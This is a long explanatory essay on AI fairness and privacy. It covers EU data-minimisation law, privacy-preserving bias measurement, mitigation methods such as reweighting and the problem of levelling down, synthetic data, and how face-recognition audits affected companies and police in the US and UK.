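The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), includes a principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, applied this principle to AI training. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers who scrape the web use precise collection criteria, filters that exclude certain categories of data, and synthetic data where possible. A filter that removes ethnicity protects the people in the data but also removes the label an auditor needs to measure ethnic bias.

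Data minimisation can allow a developer to collect labels for an audit, but the developer must first show that the audit needs them. Several of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed had seen requests fail at that point.

The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In EU law, processing includes collecting and storing data as well as using them. Sex and age are not special categories, which helps to explain why companies had data on them but not on race.

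The EU's AI Act added another exception in its Article 10(5). It allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to process special categories where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider puts technical limits on re-use and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
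- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed these data and why no others would do.

A company that obeyed all six rules could not build a lasting store of sensitive data in the name of fairness. The rules on re-use and deletion partly meet the EDRi report's call for hard limits. But the provider is the first to judge what is strictly necessary, and outsiders may never see its recorded reasons.

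In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the permission as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The proposal would extend the permission to all AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. It would also relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to this in a joint opinion in January 2026. They accepted that undetected bias can harm individuals and society, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, but wanted the stricter test back and clear limits on when the permission applied. They also feared "broad or abusive reliance" on it, according to a summary in the legal journal eucrim.

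The final text includes the test the authorities wanted but leaves out much of what they wanted on scope. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It came into force on 27 July. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows providers and deployers of other AI systems to process special categories of personal data "exceptionally and where strictly necessary", under the safeguards of Article 10(5). One example it gives is scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias can shut people out of public services. The permission is now in a new Article 4a, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the article keeps the conditions on alternatives, re-use, security and deletion.

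The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare, which means a company may process ethnicity or health data to look for bias before it is required to do so.

Legislators responded to concern about bias by creating an exception to a privacy rule, and within two years of the Act's entry into force they had extended the exception from high-risk systems to AI in general. This is the best legal evidence for the critics' claim. We don't yet know whether companies will collect much more data as a result, since the wider permission is only four months old.

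However, fairness is not the main argument for loosening European privacy law. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself is meant to simplify rules, lower costs and make companies more competitive, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and want to open personal data to AI training. The change is not yet law, but if it passes, developers will have much broader access to people's data than under an exception that requires them to delete what they collect.

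### American lenders

At the time of the interviews, US rules on collecting demographic data depended on the product. The law required lenders to record it for mortgage applicants but almost entirely barred them from doing so for other consumer credit. Regulators held lenders to rules against discrimination in both cases. Employers were closer to mortgage lenders, because government forms recorded workers' sex and race. Companies that sold hiring software could check whether one group's selection rate was at least four-fifths of another's.

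Teams with a duty to collect sensitive data don't have to persuade a lawyer that the data are necessary, which is the difficulty that stopped so many other teams. But the data can still be poor: one interviewee complained that the official categories dated from the 1960s and offered six boxes for race and two for gender.

### Measuring with less exposure

Organisations can test for bias without keeping a plain list of everyone's race or disability, but each of the usual methods still requires someone to collect some data.

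| Method | What someone still collects | Where the estimate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred attributes | Names, addresses or pictures, plus a guess about each person | Wrong guesses blur the groups together |
| Trusted third party | True labels, held outside the company | People who decline to answer |
| Encrypted statistics | True labels in scrambled form | People who decline, and exact totals that expose members of tiny groups |
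| Differentially private statistics | True labels, with noise added to the results | Small groups, where the noise swamps the count |
| Volunteer panel | Detailed labels from a few people | Volunteers who differ from ordinary users, and rare errors |

American lenders that could not ask about race inferred it, following their federal regulator's practice. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood contains 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents but only 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the method gives a 75 per cent probability that they are Black.

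Wrong guesses about race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 15 per cent for Black applicants and 10 per cent for white ones. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are white, and a twentieth of those labelled white are Black, an audit will measure rates of about 14 and 10.25 per cent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and detecting it takes about 1,190 people per group instead of 680. This assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to how the lender treats people. If the method tends to mislabel Black applicants in mostly white suburbs, and the lender treats them better than other Black applicants, the audit can exaggerate the gap.

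Inference is also limited to the categories in its source data. The surname method uses US census categories, so it cannot separate Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans. Several interviewees rejected the method because it records a person's supposed race without asking them. For some questions, though, inferred race is more useful than the race people report on a form. An auditor studying how people react to a face, for example, needs to know what race they see in it.

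A trusted third party can collect true labels, receive the company's decisions and send back only the error rates. Similarly, at some banks an internal compliance team with access to the labels tests each model and returns it if it discriminates. The engineers never see the data, but they also learn little about what went wrong. By 2022 Meta and Airbnb had begun to explore arrangements with outside parties. In Europe, a provider could find it difficult to pass labels it already holds to an outside auditor because of the condition that no other party may have access to the data.

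Encryption can remove the need to trust any one holder. In a simple version, a customer who belongs to the group has the value 1 and everyone else has 0. The customer's phone picks a random number, say 57, and sends it to one server and 1 − 57, or −56, to another. Neither number reveals anything alone. Each server adds up what it has received from all customers, and adding the two totals gives the exact size of the group. The servers then repeat the sum for only the customers the company wrongly rejected, and dividing the second result by the first gives the group's error rate. But if the group has one member, the result reveals whether the company wrongly rejected that person.

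Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each published count. The strength of the protection is set by a number, ε, such that removing one person from the data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. This noise typically shifts the measured error rate by about 0.35 percentage points in a group of 4,000, but by 35 points in a group of 40, which makes the result useless. Raising ε to 1 reduces the shift in the small group to 3.5 points, but one person's presence can then change the probability of a result almost threefold. The people with most reason to want protection are often in small groups, where measuring the error rate accurately requires weaker privacy protection.

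A volunteer panel exposes the fewest people. Some of the companies in the interviews had collected data on race for user studies, with consent, payment and legal review, and Sony's FHIBE applies the same approach to pictures of people. Panels suit systems that do the same task for everyone, such as unlocking a phone. They suit lending less well, because a volunteer who has never borrowed from the bank cannot show whether it would have been right to refuse them a loan. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer. Suppose half of a group would join a panel, and a system fails for 10 per cent of that half and 20 per cent of the other. The failure rate measured on the panel will be 10 per cent, however many volunteers join, while the rate for the whole group is 15 per cent.

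Andrus and Villeneuve point out that encryption and anonymity protect against exposure and some kinds of misuse but still let the company choose the categories and define fairness. They suggest combining these methods with data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how others may use them, or with trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data. They concede that poorer people might join mainly for money and so give up more privacy than others, and that pooled data can still expose people who never joined. They also doubt that cooperatives or trusts will form unless someone compels companies to deal with them.

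## Bias mitigation that collects no new data

A developer who knows which group a system serves badly can often narrow the error gap with data they already have. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys describing over 300 methods of bias mitigation. Researchers usually sort such methods by whether they adjust the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. The paper mentions data collection only as an example of work outside these categories.

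This counts against the strong version of the critics' claim, that fairness work in itself extends data capture. A list of published methods doesn't show what companies do, but Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) write in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* that companies rarely try many fairness algorithms and mostly tune the models they have, which also requires no new data.

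Most of the methods do require the developer to know who belongs to which group.

| Method | Starts from | What changes | Whose group the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | Training examples | How much or how often each example counts | Everyone in the training data |
| Constraint during training | Training examples | The goal of training | Everyone in the training data |
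| Group thresholds or calibration | A finished model's scores | The cut-off or the score | Usually everyone the system judges |
| Different architecture | Training examples | The structure of the model | Everyone in the training data, or only a test set |
| Deletion | Training examples | Which records, labels or facts remain | Usually everyone in the training data |

### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each example counts during training. A widely used formula, from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives a weight to each combination of group and outcome:

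weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ number in the data

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 110, or 11 per cent, have a disease. The smaller of two groups has 200 patients, so 22 of them would be ill if the disease were equally common in both groups. The records show 30 ill patients in the smaller group, so each of those 30 counts as 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73, of a patient.

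| Patients | In the data | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, ill | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
| Larger group, well | 720 | 712 | 0.99 |
| Smaller group, ill | 30 | 22 | 0.73 |
| Smaller group, well | 170 | 178 | 1.05 |

After weighting, both groups have an illness rate of 11 per cent. This would be an improvement if the difference in the records came from prejudice, such as assessors underrating women. But if the smaller group really is ill more often, a model trained with these weights learns to underestimate its risk.

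Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated such a case 3,000 times, with 10,000 people each time. A minority made up a fifth of the people and had a disease rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the majority. Before reweighting, the model missed 30.7 per cent of the minority's cases and about 41 per cent of the majority's. Reweighting narrowed this gap from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases, and the model now missed 36.8 per cent of them. For every 10,000 people, it missed about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the shift.

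The minority suffered most of the harm because the formula shifts each group towards the overall disease rate, which is close to the majority's. When the minority had the lower disease rate, the same shift helped it. The share of its cases that the model missed fell by 11.2 percentage points, while the majority's rose by 2.0.

A hospital can't always tell from its records which of these situations it is in. American women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so a low recorded rate may reflect only missed diagnoses. In that case, raising their predicted risk would correct an error. The developer needs to know how the labels were produced, and can't learn that from more records of the same kind.

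Resampling works similarly but changes how often the model trains on an example, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with rare languages. A developer can also subsample, which shrinks the dataset by dropping examples from the larger group until the groups are the same size.

### Constraints and thresholds

A constraint tells the training procedure to minimise error without letting the groups drift too far apart. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, use a common version:

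|average of (z − z̄) × d| ≤ c

For each person, z is 1 if they belong to the protected group and 0 if they don't, and z̄ is the average of z. The distance d is how far the person is from the model's decision boundary, positive on the favourable side and negative on the unfavourable side. The developer chooses the limit c.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to the group. Their average distance is −0.2, and the other applicants' is 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. If c is 0.05, training must reduce the difference between the averages from 0.8 to 0.2. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the multiplier is about 0.02 instead of 0.25, so the same limit would allow a difference of about 2.6 and may do nothing to protect the group.

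Zhang and colleagues also show how a method of this kind can create demand for data. They added records that lacked the outcome but included the protected attribute, because larger training sets make it easier to combine fairness with accuracy. They describe such unlabelled data as abundant, though a critic would ask why companies hold so much of it.

Another approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest error, so as to minimise that error.

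Developers can also change the score at which a decision is made without changing the model. A lender that normally requires a score of 60 might accept 55 from a group whose scores understate its reliability, but it must then know every applicant's group. Calibrating scores by group, as in the hospital study, usually requires this too. Hsu and colleagues note that adjustments to outputs are comparatively easy to add to an existing system, so the easiest fix for engineers may also require the most sensitive data. They advise developers to test how much they can achieve with less of this data. A small set of volunteers who disclose their group may be enough to tune a model.

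### Changing the model or deleting data

Some architectures share most of a network between groups but give each group its own final layer. This requires group labels during training. A developer can instead try several ordinary models and keep the one that serves the worst-off group best, which requires group labels only for the people in the test data. Hsu and colleagues compared nearly 400 variations on ten datasets. Plain XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, often did better on both accuracy and fairness than neural networks with a fairness method added.

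Some methods reduce bias by deleting the data from which a model learns it. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LTDD, a method that finds the biased part of a feature and excludes it. More of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group got a favourable decision in 16 of 32 tasks, and fewer did in 2. FairSMOTE, which removes labels that seem biased and also rebalances the data, helped the group in 21 tasks and never significantly harmed it.

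Deletion can also reduce data collection, because a company that finds a kind of information harmful or useless can stop asking for it. Deletion can improve accuracy too. The skin-cancer classifier was more accurate without 7,401 images from one study.

### Levelling down

A developer can equalise error rates by making a system worse. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down when the better-served group loses accuracy and nobody else benefits. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 70 per cent in another. Lowering the first figure to 70 would close the gap, but the program would miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group without helping anyone in the second.

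Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms people arbitrarily and can rarely be justified. They would instead set a minimum standard for every group, such as detecting 85 per cent of cancers. The developer could meet it by lowering the threshold for the worse-served group, though this would usually cause more false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

Levelling down is common in image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on photographs of celebrities, and every method reduced accuracy for the worst-served group. The researchers attribute this to the size of modern networks. A large network can learn its training pictures almost perfectly, so its error rates on them are close to zero for every group and already satisfy a constraint that they be similar. The gap between groups appears only on new pictures,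 where a method can still narrow it by making the model worse in general.

Tan, Hu and Zhang repeated the test with 13 methods on seven image datasets and compared each result with that of an ordinary model they had tuned carefully. The table shows how many datasets had each result for six of the methods.

| Method | Both groups gained | Only the worse-served gained | Both lost | Only the better-served gained |
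|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distortion of pictures (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate classifiers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Penalty for gaps (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Adjusted thresholds (OxonFair, six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Across all 13 methods, both groups did worse in 39 of 90 comparisons. Some losses were tiny. On one face dataset, group DRO lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 91.8 to 91.4 per cent, which could be chance. But a method that barely changes accuracy for any group is a poor reason to record everyone's race.

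RandAugment did best, although its inventors did not design it for fairness. It alters the training pictures at random, for instance by rotating them, and does not use group labels. Tan, Hu and Zhang credit it with consistent gains in parity, but their results show that the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. On one of these, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 66.3 to 67.7 per cent while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. A company that has to report the gap might therefore reject a method it would adopt if it had to report accuracy for the worst-served group.

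Levelling down also affects probabilities. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), group DRO removed the differences between groups in how far a comment filter's stated probabilities were from the truth, but it did this by making them unreliable for everyone. The average discrepancy rose from 0.013 to 0.134. Optimising thresholds can have a similar effect. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that one method for doing so lowered every subgroup's results by a similar amount. To equalise both false alarms and misses, the method has to bring all groups to a level the worst-served group can reach.

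Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes experiments with real advertisements in which the change reduced the disparities measured under the settlement. The change also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

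Results on tabular data are better for the disadvantaged. Chen, Li and colleagues ran eight methods on data about income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care. The share of deserving people in the disadvantaged group who got a favourable decision rose in 55.5 per cent of cases and fell in 4.3 per cent. In the privileged group, it fell in about half. The methods had mostly moved benefits from the privileged group to the disadvantaged one. More undeserving people in the disadvantaged group also got favourable decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues tend to count this as a benefit, but it is doubtful that a loan benefits a borrower who can't repay it.

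They then applied one method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the gains without making the privileged group worse off. On average, the overall rate of favourable decisions was just 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. However, the system would need access to each person's group membership when it made the decision.

### When nobody has group labels

Some methods try to help a badly served group without knowing who is in it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) sorts them into six families, some of which still obtain group information through proxies or third parties. Others look for people on whom the model does badly. One such method, JTT, trains a model, identifies the examples it gets wrong and trains again with more weight on them. But a model may get an example wrong because the label is wrong, and the extra weight would then teach it the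 error.

The table, from *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), gives accuracy in per cent for the worst-served group in two datasets. One contains celebrities' faces. The other contains birds, and a model that relies on their usual backgrounds may mistake a water bird on land for a land bird.

| Method | Group labels | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| The study's own correction | None | 63.8 | 53.8 |
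| JTT | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The correction without group labels helped, but left the worst-served group far behind. The lack of labels explains only part of the difference from the other methods, which also retrained the model and, for the birds, used a larger network. DFR did about as well as group DRO although it used group labels only for the validation set, the examples that developers set aside for tuning. This suggests that developers may need to ask far fewer people about their group than the training set contains.

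Alloula, Jones and colleagues point out in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) that many methods advertised as label-free still use group labels for tuning. They also found that using the wrong labels can be worse than using none. In an earlier case, a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex, and resampling by sex did not help. Other researchers found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as clues to disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model did equally well for both sexes.

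Alloula and colleagues recreated this problem in four datasets and trained 306 models with different groupings. Some groupings improved results greatly, and others gave worse results than ordinary training. A gap in results between men and women is therefore not enough reason to collect everyone's sex to fix it, because the useful label may instead describe the equipment in the picture.

### Synthetic faces and records

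Synthetic data are artificial examples that developers use in place of real ones. If a lender has 50 records from a group and wants 500, software can generate the other 450. A simple technique, SMOTE, takes the records of two similar people and creates a new one with values between theirs. From one applicant who earns $20,000 and owes $4,000 and another who earns $30,000 and owes $8,000, it might create a third who earns $25,000 and owes $6,000. The lender doesn't have to ask anyone for more data, but all 450 artificial applicants lie between the 50 real ones. If those 50 include no self-employed people, the larger set will contain no information about them either.

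Developers make synthetic faces in two main ways, both of which start from real people's faces. They train a generative model on photographs to produce new ones, or they use a graphics program to change the hair, skin and expression on scans of real heads. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, notes that many of the real datasets used to make them were collected by crawling the web without consent.

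Experiments on whether synthetic examples close real gaps have had mixed results. Zietlow and colleagues generated extra pictures by blending real ones inside an image generator. When they targeted these at whichever of four groups had the lowest accuracy, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. When they added such pictures without targeting, accuracy for the worst-served group reached only 61.8 per cent.

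*SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large collection of synthetic people, with equal numbers by age, race and gender. Models trained on it treated groups more equally in face recognition and two other tasks while remaining useful. The paper warns that equal labels do not guarantee equal variety. If the generator learned from few faces of a certain kind, its new faces of that kind may be less realistic or too similar to each other.

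Other results are less encouraging. According to *Beyond Real Faces*, most synthetic datasets produced models that were less accurate for every ethnic group than models trained on real photographs. One synthetic dataset, VariFace, did better than a standard real one, but models were still more accurate for white faces whichever dataset they were trained on. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), training on artificially blurred pictures made models more accurate, but the differences between groups did not systematically shrink, and false matches remained most common for African faces. The blurring was meant to help with poor cameras, so this is a weak test of synthetic data designed for balance, but it does show that a general gain in accuracy can be uneven across groups.

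Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data can make matters worse by hiding two problems. They call the first diversity-washing, which means answering criticism of a dataset with variety that is only superficial. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 faces, but they derive from 511 scans, including 30 of Black men and even fewer of several other groups. The finished faces could be balanced in number even though a few people determined what a whole group looks like. Norman had encountered a similar problem when he used a commercial face generator to test recognition software. He asked for random races and got mostly white people, with no variations for Black women.

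The other problem is consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models trained on it. Whitney and Norman fear that synthetic data will weaken this remedy, because investigators would have to trace a model back through generated pictures to the photographs that trained the generator. People who don't know that their faces were used can't object, withdraw or take part in decisions about the system.

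Whitney and Norman's examples show that both things can happen, but they did not measure whether models trained on FaceSynthetics had larger error gaps. The small number of scans also has an advantage, because a company can realistically inform and pay 511 people but could hardly do so for 100,000. Those 511 people still cannot consent for the people the resulting system will be used to judge. Whitney and Norman see a legitimate use for synthetic data that the communities concerned create for their own purposes.

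The EU AI Act favours synthetic data over sensitive data. This spares people from disclosing their ethnicity, but it also directs providers towards generators that may have been trained on data from people who never agreed to its use.

### How far the critique reaches

The objection to data collection is weak when a developer reweights old records, deletes a biased label or chooses a better model. It is stronger when a company sets a different threshold for each group, because the company may then have to record each new applicant's group. It applies fully to a synthetic dataset whose generator was trained on scraped faces, even if the developer who uses the dataset never collects a photograph.

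When methods that collect no new data fail, that failure can also lead developers to collect more. Zietlow and colleagues looked for ways to help badly served groups with a fixed dataset, but they still advise developers to gather more data about those groups if they can. A developer who has tried the alternatives and found that they only level down has a better case for collecting more data than one who starts by asking for it.

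The critics' remaining points apply even to methods that collect no new data. The company usually chooses the measure of success, and RandAugment's results look like a failure by one measure and a success by another. Reweighting a model also doesn't change what the system is for, and Hungary's police could use a reweighted model just as easily to fine people at a banned march. Even the case against levelling down depends on the system's purpose, because missing more cancers harms patients but missing more marchers in a police search spares them.

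## Whether bias mitigation has changed who holds power

A company can make its system fairer and still decide alone what the system is for. In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued that people should ask how AI shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) summarises her argument as a call for ethical work that brings concrete change for the most marginalised people and moves power towards them from the most powerful.

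Without a definition, a company could claim to have shifted power by holding a focus group. One checkable definition is that power has shifted if the people whom a system affects have gained the ability to do at least one of these things:

- refuse to give their data without losing something they need
- stop a deployment
- set the system's purpose, or rule some purposes out
- own the data, or license them on their own terms
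- obtain redress when the system harms them

Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, want the people most vulnerable to discrimination to help design AI systems and choose the training data. Including them shifts power only if the developer has to accept their decisions. Advice to companies has the same limit. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) applies Kalluri's question to product managers and encourages them to discuss what their company is unwilling to do, but the company still makes the final decision.

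The checklist misses some things. Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice*, argues that European responses to unjust data systems have favoured individual rights and markets over collective action. Someone who uses a legal right to delete her photograph has gained a power on the list, but the deletion barely affects a company with a billion other photographs. The list also treats "the people affected" as if they agreed, when some residents may want police cameras on their street and others may not. And it ignores the scale of a change, so a three-month pause by one police force and a permanent national ban both count equally as stopping a deployment.

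### What the named companies changed

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the parliamentary portraits through the three companies' programs again in August 2018, 15 months after the tests for *Gender Shades*. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the four groups.

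| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall accuracy improved. Amazon and Kairos misclassified no lighter-skinned men, but misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

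This suggests that naming a company makes it act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew how the test worked and could build something similar. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's retest found 17 per cent. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99 per cent confidence.

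The audit succeeded as a way of closing error gaps, and it showed that outsiders could influence three large companies. But the women the programs had misclassified gained none of the powers on the list. The companies chose how to repair the programs. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their improved products, which fits Hoffmann's account of how a repair can bring good publicity.

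### From repairs to withdrawals

The audit affected power more through the people who cited it. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies including the FBI. Amazon had earlier responded to a critical test of its software by arguing that a technology should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it.

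In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

Evidence of bias had been public for more than two years by then, so the protests were probably the trigger, though the evidence gave protesters and companies a specific fault to point to. Microsoft's decision also counts against the idea that better accuracy removes the main objection. Microsoft had nearly closed its gap in August 2018, and it still stopped selling to the police. (The audits tested gender classification, however, not identification.)

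The withdrawals stopped some deployments, but the companies made the decision and could reverse it. Police could also buy from many other developers.

Local bans, such as those in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, moved more power to the public. Civil-liberties groups had run coordinated campaigns for public control of police surveillance. Residents could hold elected councillors responsible for the decision, which they can't do with Microsoft's managers.

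Some of the restrictions did not last. California's suspension of face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission. A year later the state allowed them to use it under several conditions. One was that the software must have scored at least 98 per cent for correct matches in federal tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups. This is good evidence for the critics' fear that reducing bias can make a system harder to oppose, because the legislature made similar accuracy across groups a condition of use. But legislators may have wanted to lift the ban anyway and added the condition as a safeguard.

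### British police and the match threshold

A British case shows what can happen when fixing bias has drawbacks for the police. Since 2014, forces have been able to run face searches on the Police National Database, which now holds more than 19 million custody pictures. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

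The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a stricter threshold for facial recognition matches, which greatly reduced the bias, but it reversed the order the next month. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and that forces had complained about losing investigative leads. Some of those leads would have been correct and others would have pointed to innocent people, but the documents don't show how many there were of each.

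The people whom the looser threshold put at risk had no part in this decision, and neither did the data protection regulator, which could have questioned it. *UK reconsiders facial-recognition regulatory regime after evidence of bias* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the regulator was disappointed to have learned of the bias only recently, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The regulator then demanded "urgent clarity" from the Home Office (Quinn, *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*).

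Evidence of bias stopped one deployment, at least for a time. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a University of Cambridge study of cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras misidentified six people, four of them Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If mistakes had fallen on people at random, at least four of the six would have been Black about 4 per cent of the time, which suggests bias but rests on very few errors.

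The study also found that the cameras were more likely to recognise people on the watchlist if they were Black. To close that gap, the police would have to find more white suspects or fewer Black ones. A more accurate system could therefore be fairer and catch more people.

### Limits and expansion together

In November 2026 the British government announced new limits on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a watchdog that can, in extreme cases only, ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. Police will have to use independently tested software and show that each use of face recognition is proportionate. Private companies will get a separate code of practice.

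The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face-recognition cameras. It also describes a new algorithm for searching stored pictures as "highly accurate and without bias", and forces can adopt it from 2027.

Both readings of the history fit this announcement. Evidence of bias helped lead to limits, since testing for bias is one of the new duties and members of Parliament had questioned the government after the test results came out. The Home Office, however, credits the limits to a public consultation that covered much more than bias. The government also presents equal accuracy as a reason for the public to trust a technology whose use it is expanding.

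But inaccuracy does not seem to have held the police back. Forces ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and they chose the looser threshold knowing it was biased. They would probably have kept searching without a better algorithm. The better algorithm mainly weakens one argument opponents could have used in court or Parliament.

Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that railway police in London spent £320,000 on live facial recognition and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced only one false match but led directly to no arrests. Unequal errors were therefore a small problem in the trial, and opponents would have had to object to the scanning itself or to the waste of money.

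A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, went better for the police. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnapping. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before, although it could have fallen for other reasons. The police planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, but Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, wanted them to wait until Parliament had legislated.

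If the government keeps its promises, a regulator and the courts will be able to stop a deployment. That would shift power, though not directly to the people scanned. Anyone who has to walk past a camera will still find it hard to refuse collection. Redress is also weak. Police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, for 30 minutes after London's cameras misidentified him. He is suing the police. In 2026 a UK parliamentary committee was still asking the Home Office how it tracked wrongful arrests that relied on face recognition.

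The British evidence suggests that bias findings lead to rules about how police use face recognition. They have had much less effect on whether police use it. The American city bans had a greater effect because the councils were willing to refuse the technology altogether, and a finding of bias gave them another reason to do so.

### When fairness lost official support

The United States offers a rough test of whether fairness drives data collection. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as they could. Under these rules, a practice that harms one protected group more than others without a good enough reason can be unlawful, even if nobody intended this. In July, in an order on "woke AI", he told agencies to buy only language models that met the order's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. He described diversity,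 equity and inclusion there as an ideology to keep out of such models.

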